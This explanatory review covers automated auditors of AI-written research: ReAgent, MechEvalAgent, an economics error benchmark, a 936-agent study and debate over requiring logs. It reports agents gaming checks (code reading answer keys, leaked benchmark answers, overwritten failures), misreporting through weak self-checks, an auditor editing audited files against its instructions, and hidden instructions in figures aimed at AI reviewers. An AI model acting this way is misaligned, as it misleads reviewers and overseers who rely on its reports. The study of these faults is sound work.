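Part of the gap comes from the test's design. Leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own output, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand. To create a leak, they added the test set to the training set in the code and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If its text stayed the same, a model that read only the paper had no evidence of the leak. Real leaks often leave no trace in the paper either, but they can be much subtler than a merged dataset, so the 80% may be too optimistic for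 them.

False alarms would also matter more in practice than in a test where half the projects are faulty. If 100 of 1,000 papers had leakage, the model, given logs and code, would flag 83 of them, but also 198 of the 900 sound papers. Only 30% of its 281 flags would be correct. An editor could use such a model to decide which papers to examine more closely, but not to decide which to reject.

### Comparing the paper's claims with its code

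Newer auditing tools both read the code and run it. *Beyond the Text* (September 2026) describes ReAgent, which lists a paper's claims, finds the code behind each one and checks whether they match. It then runs the relevant experiments. It is allowed to repair a broken file path but not to change the method.

Its developers tested it on AutoSOTA, a collection of 188 repositories by automated research agents. They had to exclude 92 of them, 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Among the remaining 96, a manual audit found 28 whose code did not match the paper or had a related fault, such as leakage. The developers compared ReAgent with Codex and with an adapted version of the auditor from Luo and colleagues, using GPT-5.4 for all three. The published accuracy and recall imply these counts for the part of the audit that doesn't run the code:

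| Auditor | Faulty repositories flagged, out of 28 | Sound repositories flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 | 66 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |

The adapted auditor caught every faulty repository by flagging almost everything. ReAgent was far more selective, with an accuracy of 78%. Most of the repositories were sound, so an auditor that flagged nothing would have scored 71%. Unlike such an auditor, ReAgent found 23 of the 28 faults, though it also raised 16 false alarms.

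The most common faults were code that differed substantially from the described method (10 repositories) and leakage (7). Only one repository had hardcoded results. In one case, the paper credited lower error in estimating treatment effects to one technique, but the code implemented a different one.

In the manual audit, 33 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, but the code in eight of them did not support the paper's claims. Rerunning the code would not have exposed this mismatch. ReAgent caught seven of the eight cases by reading the code.

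Most of the failed reruns had practical causes, such as missing data or broken scripts. One paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could run only the last stage of the experiment and got 30.66. The file that should have contained a trained model was a web page, probably saved after a failed download. ReAgent recorded the rerun as blocked instead of calling the claim false. For another paper, Codex ran a simplified version of the experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement. ReAgent then reproduced the improvement with the full procedure.

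### Running the code again

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, suits this kind of audit because researchers can often test its claims by rerunning an experiment or trying the experiment on another model. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an auditing agent for this field. It answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether the code runs and gives the reported results, and whether the findings hold in new settings.

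The test covered 30 research outputs, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people. The auditing agent and a human expert answered the same checklist for each output, and they agreed on more than 80% of the answers. When the agent could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%, which is worse than coin flips would achieve on yes-or-no questions. The versions that could not run code marked too many items as failed, apparently because they treated missing evidence as a fault. Many of the items concern whether something works when run, so an auditor that cannot run it was bound to do badly.

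The experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had not reported. Some of the 51 may be false alarms, because Bai and colleagues ran the agent three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. The experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had also co-written the study, and only one expert examined each output.

MechEvalAgent found one of the additional problems by following the paper's description instead of repeating the code. An agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for a proposed mechanism, but its code used only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`), and its report did not mention this. MechEvalAgent used all the examples, as the written instructions specified, and got 0.72. The correct figure was better than the reported one, so the restriction was probably not an attempt to improve the result.

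In another case, a human expert criticised an agent for switching to a different language model without justification. The expert had missed the cause, a silent fallback in the code that switched models only when the intended one failed to load.

#### Reproducible numbers with a wrong conclusion

A repository can match its paper in every detail and still support a false conclusion. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the code for the first draft of each of five agent-written studies and reproduced the reported numbers in all five. For one draft, the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original. Four of the five drafts still needed major revision.

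The most serious problem was in the draft with the identical rerun. It reported that adding embeddings, numerical representations of the data, changed the predictions. But the agent's planned negative controls, which used shuffled embeddings and other random seeds, changed the predictions just as much. Before seeing the results, the agent had also written a rule for when to qualify its conclusion, but it did not apply the rule in the abstract. After the review, it wrote that the study had not established an effect of the embeddings. In another draft, the adjustment being tested had almost nothing to correct, so it was predictable that it would make no difference.

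### How good automated checkers have become

The strongest detection figures come from economics. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's benchmark uses the CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) codebook, which defines the errors that a checker should find in papers about public policy. In February 2026, the best models missed one error in six. By July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% of the errors in papers that each contained one error. The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

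The 99% figure is recall, the share of errors found. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of flags that are correct, on an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, so the 99% has no matching precision figure. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, which matters for agent-written papers because their faulty claims tend to cluster. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to identify papers that no longer needed a human check.

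#### The 936-agent study

In November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, which reported a broader test of agents as reviewers. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work over twelve weeks. Most of the studies involved training or examining small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

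One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total. Its referees read only the text of submissions. In a test, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though those versions disclosed the limitation. The agent that edited the journal concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

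When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and, within 15 minutes, found a mismatch between code and claims in each. One program looked up the answer key to verify its answers, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Three submissions are too few to estimate how common such faults are, but referees who read only the text would have trouble finding any of the three.

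A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. A plausible criticism is therefore often wrong or unimportant, and running the test is a better guide to how serious a problem is than the referee's opinion.

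The agents were much worse at interpreting results than at checking numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, an online service returned thousands of rate-limit errors because it had received too many requests, and the agents plotted these errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The plot could still have matched the output files perfectly, so comparing them might not have revealed the mistake.

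### Agents that check their own work

Most of the previous examples involve a separate auditor, but agents are more lenient when they check their own work. *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which agents write follow-up papers, examined the records of 64 randomly chosen attempts across all nine agents. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it.

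One of these agents, Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes each. Its launch script included those families at only one size, which left out four planned runs. The agent then wrote a second script to check that every run had finished, but it took the list of expected runs from the launch script, so the check reported "41/41" runs complete. The agent kept trusting this check in later reviews, although it had never compared the list with its original plan.

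The count was correct, but it could not show that a planned run had never been scheduled. A script that read the list of runs from the original plan would have found the gap. Other self-checks can fail in the same way. For example, if an agent misunderstands a metric, its test of the scoring code will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

Developers can also audit their own systems. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google agent that wrote 86 papers. The developers reran the code behind each reported number, looked for reward hacking, compared the described methods with the code and checked all 1,814 references. They report that the papers passed every check. This is a more thorough audit than most systems receive, but the developers decided what counted as a pass. An outside team could use the released code to repeat the audit.

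Separate auditors can be lenient too. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was auditing to make them pass, although its instructions forbade edits. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect any further edits. An auditor should therefore work on a read-only copy of the project.

### Disagreement between auditors

Whether a paper passes can depend on which model audits it. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 *Into the Unknown* submissions, it passed twice as many as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. On the individual integrity criteria, the two judges agreed 81% of the time. This sounds high, but most criteria are passes, so the judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

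κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa was 0.38, which implies a chance agreement of about 70%. The judges therefore achieved only 38% of the possible improvement over chance.

Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. Opus 5.5 graded all three groups more leniently than the other judge did, especially Anthropic's agents, but the difference in leniency between groups could be due to chance. Nobody has checked the disputed criteria by hand, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. Until someone does, comparisons between agents graded by the same judge are more trustworthy than the pass rate.

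Repeated reviews by the same model can also keep finding faults. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reviewed reports it had not written, repeating the review until it approved each one. This took between 3 and 21 rounds per report, and the second-to-last round always found substantive problems. One report gave a count of 71 where the count in the data was 67. Some of the later problems came from repairs made after earlier rounds, so a corrected report needs another audit.

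Authors may also try to influence the auditor. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) summarises cases from Retraction Watch in which published figures contained hidden instructions that could steer AI reviewers. Code and logs contain far more text than figures, so a dishonest author has more places to hide such instructions.

### Whether venues should require logs

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the code and complete logs of any research an AI system carried out autonomously. Auditors often get only the code. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. The share with full logs may be lower still, because systems with only their seeds released counted toward the 38%.

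The strongest reason to require logs is that some faults are almost impossible to find without them. If an agent reports the best of ten runs, the final code may contain no sign of the other nine. Reading logs also takes much less time than repeating experiments. The official judge took about 63 hours to evaluate all 135 *Into the Unknown* submissions, or 28 minutes each, while the agents had taken 1,943 hours to produce them.

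Storing and processing the files would take substantial resources, however. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not run their checker on 33 of the 135 submissions. Sixteen needed more than 10 gigabytes of storage, 15 had result files too large to process within the time limit, and two failed for other reasons. Publishing everything could also expose private information. Some of the repositories in the ReAgent test contained login credentials, and logs from medical research could contain patient data. A venue could reduce this risk by showing the logs only to auditors, but then other researchers could not check the audit.

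Requiring records would not guarantee that they are usable. *Into the Unknown* told agents to submit materials such as a plan written before the experiments and a training log for each seed, but 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files. Logs can also be false. Luo and colleagues edited logs by hand to build their test, and a dishonest author could do the same or leave out unsuccessful runs. Preventing this would require software that records the runs as they happen and that neither the agent nor the author can edit.

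Some venues have taken smaller steps. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) required authors to disclose publicly how they had used AI, and published its AI reviewers' prompts and reviews. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a process in which authors first complete a checklist, stating for each experimental table or figure how uncertain the results are and how long the code takes to run. An agent then checks and runs the code, and records separately whether the code ran, what problems the agent found and whether the results agree with the paper. Keeping these findings separate protects authors who cannot share private data or who submit a short demonstration because the full experiment takes too long.

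On balance, venues have good reason to require logs when an agent ran the experiments, because the agent's software can usually save them automatically. A venue could first ask for a list of every run with its settings and final scores, which would take little space and expose most selective reporting, and then ask for the full logs of the runs behind the main claims. Requiring logs is harder to justify when researchers used an AI model only to write a few functions, since they may have no complete record to submit.

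### What human reviewers still add

Human reviewers found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In one study of how language models handle instructions in several languages, an agent reported that a neuron had a support value of +0.13. This was supposed to be an average over all the tasks, but a reviewer noticed that it came from the translation task alone. Because the number did appear in the files, the reviewer had to understand what the average was meant to cover to catch the error.

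Bai and colleagues suggest that automated auditors should check whether code runs and produces the reported results, while people should judge a study's interpretation, scope and contribution. This division fits the 936-agent study, where agents reproduced numbers reliably but often drew the wrong conclusion from them. But the division is rough, because an automated audit can find a contradiction between a result and its interpretation, and in this case the human reviewer caught a misreported number.

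People cannot do all the checking. The experts in Bai and colleagues' test averaged 2.2 hours per output, while the agent took about half an hour to an hour. At the experts' rate, checking each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 once would add about 47,000 hours to normal peer review. The experts also missed problems in the time they spent, especially those that appear only when someone runs the code.

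A reviewer with one hour could spend it on the paper's main claim, starting from an automated report that lists the code, run and result file behind that claim. They could check whether the experiment tests the claim, whether the baseline is fair and whether the negative controls support the conclusion. They could also examine any criticism that would overturn the result if true, including any the automated auditor rated as minor.
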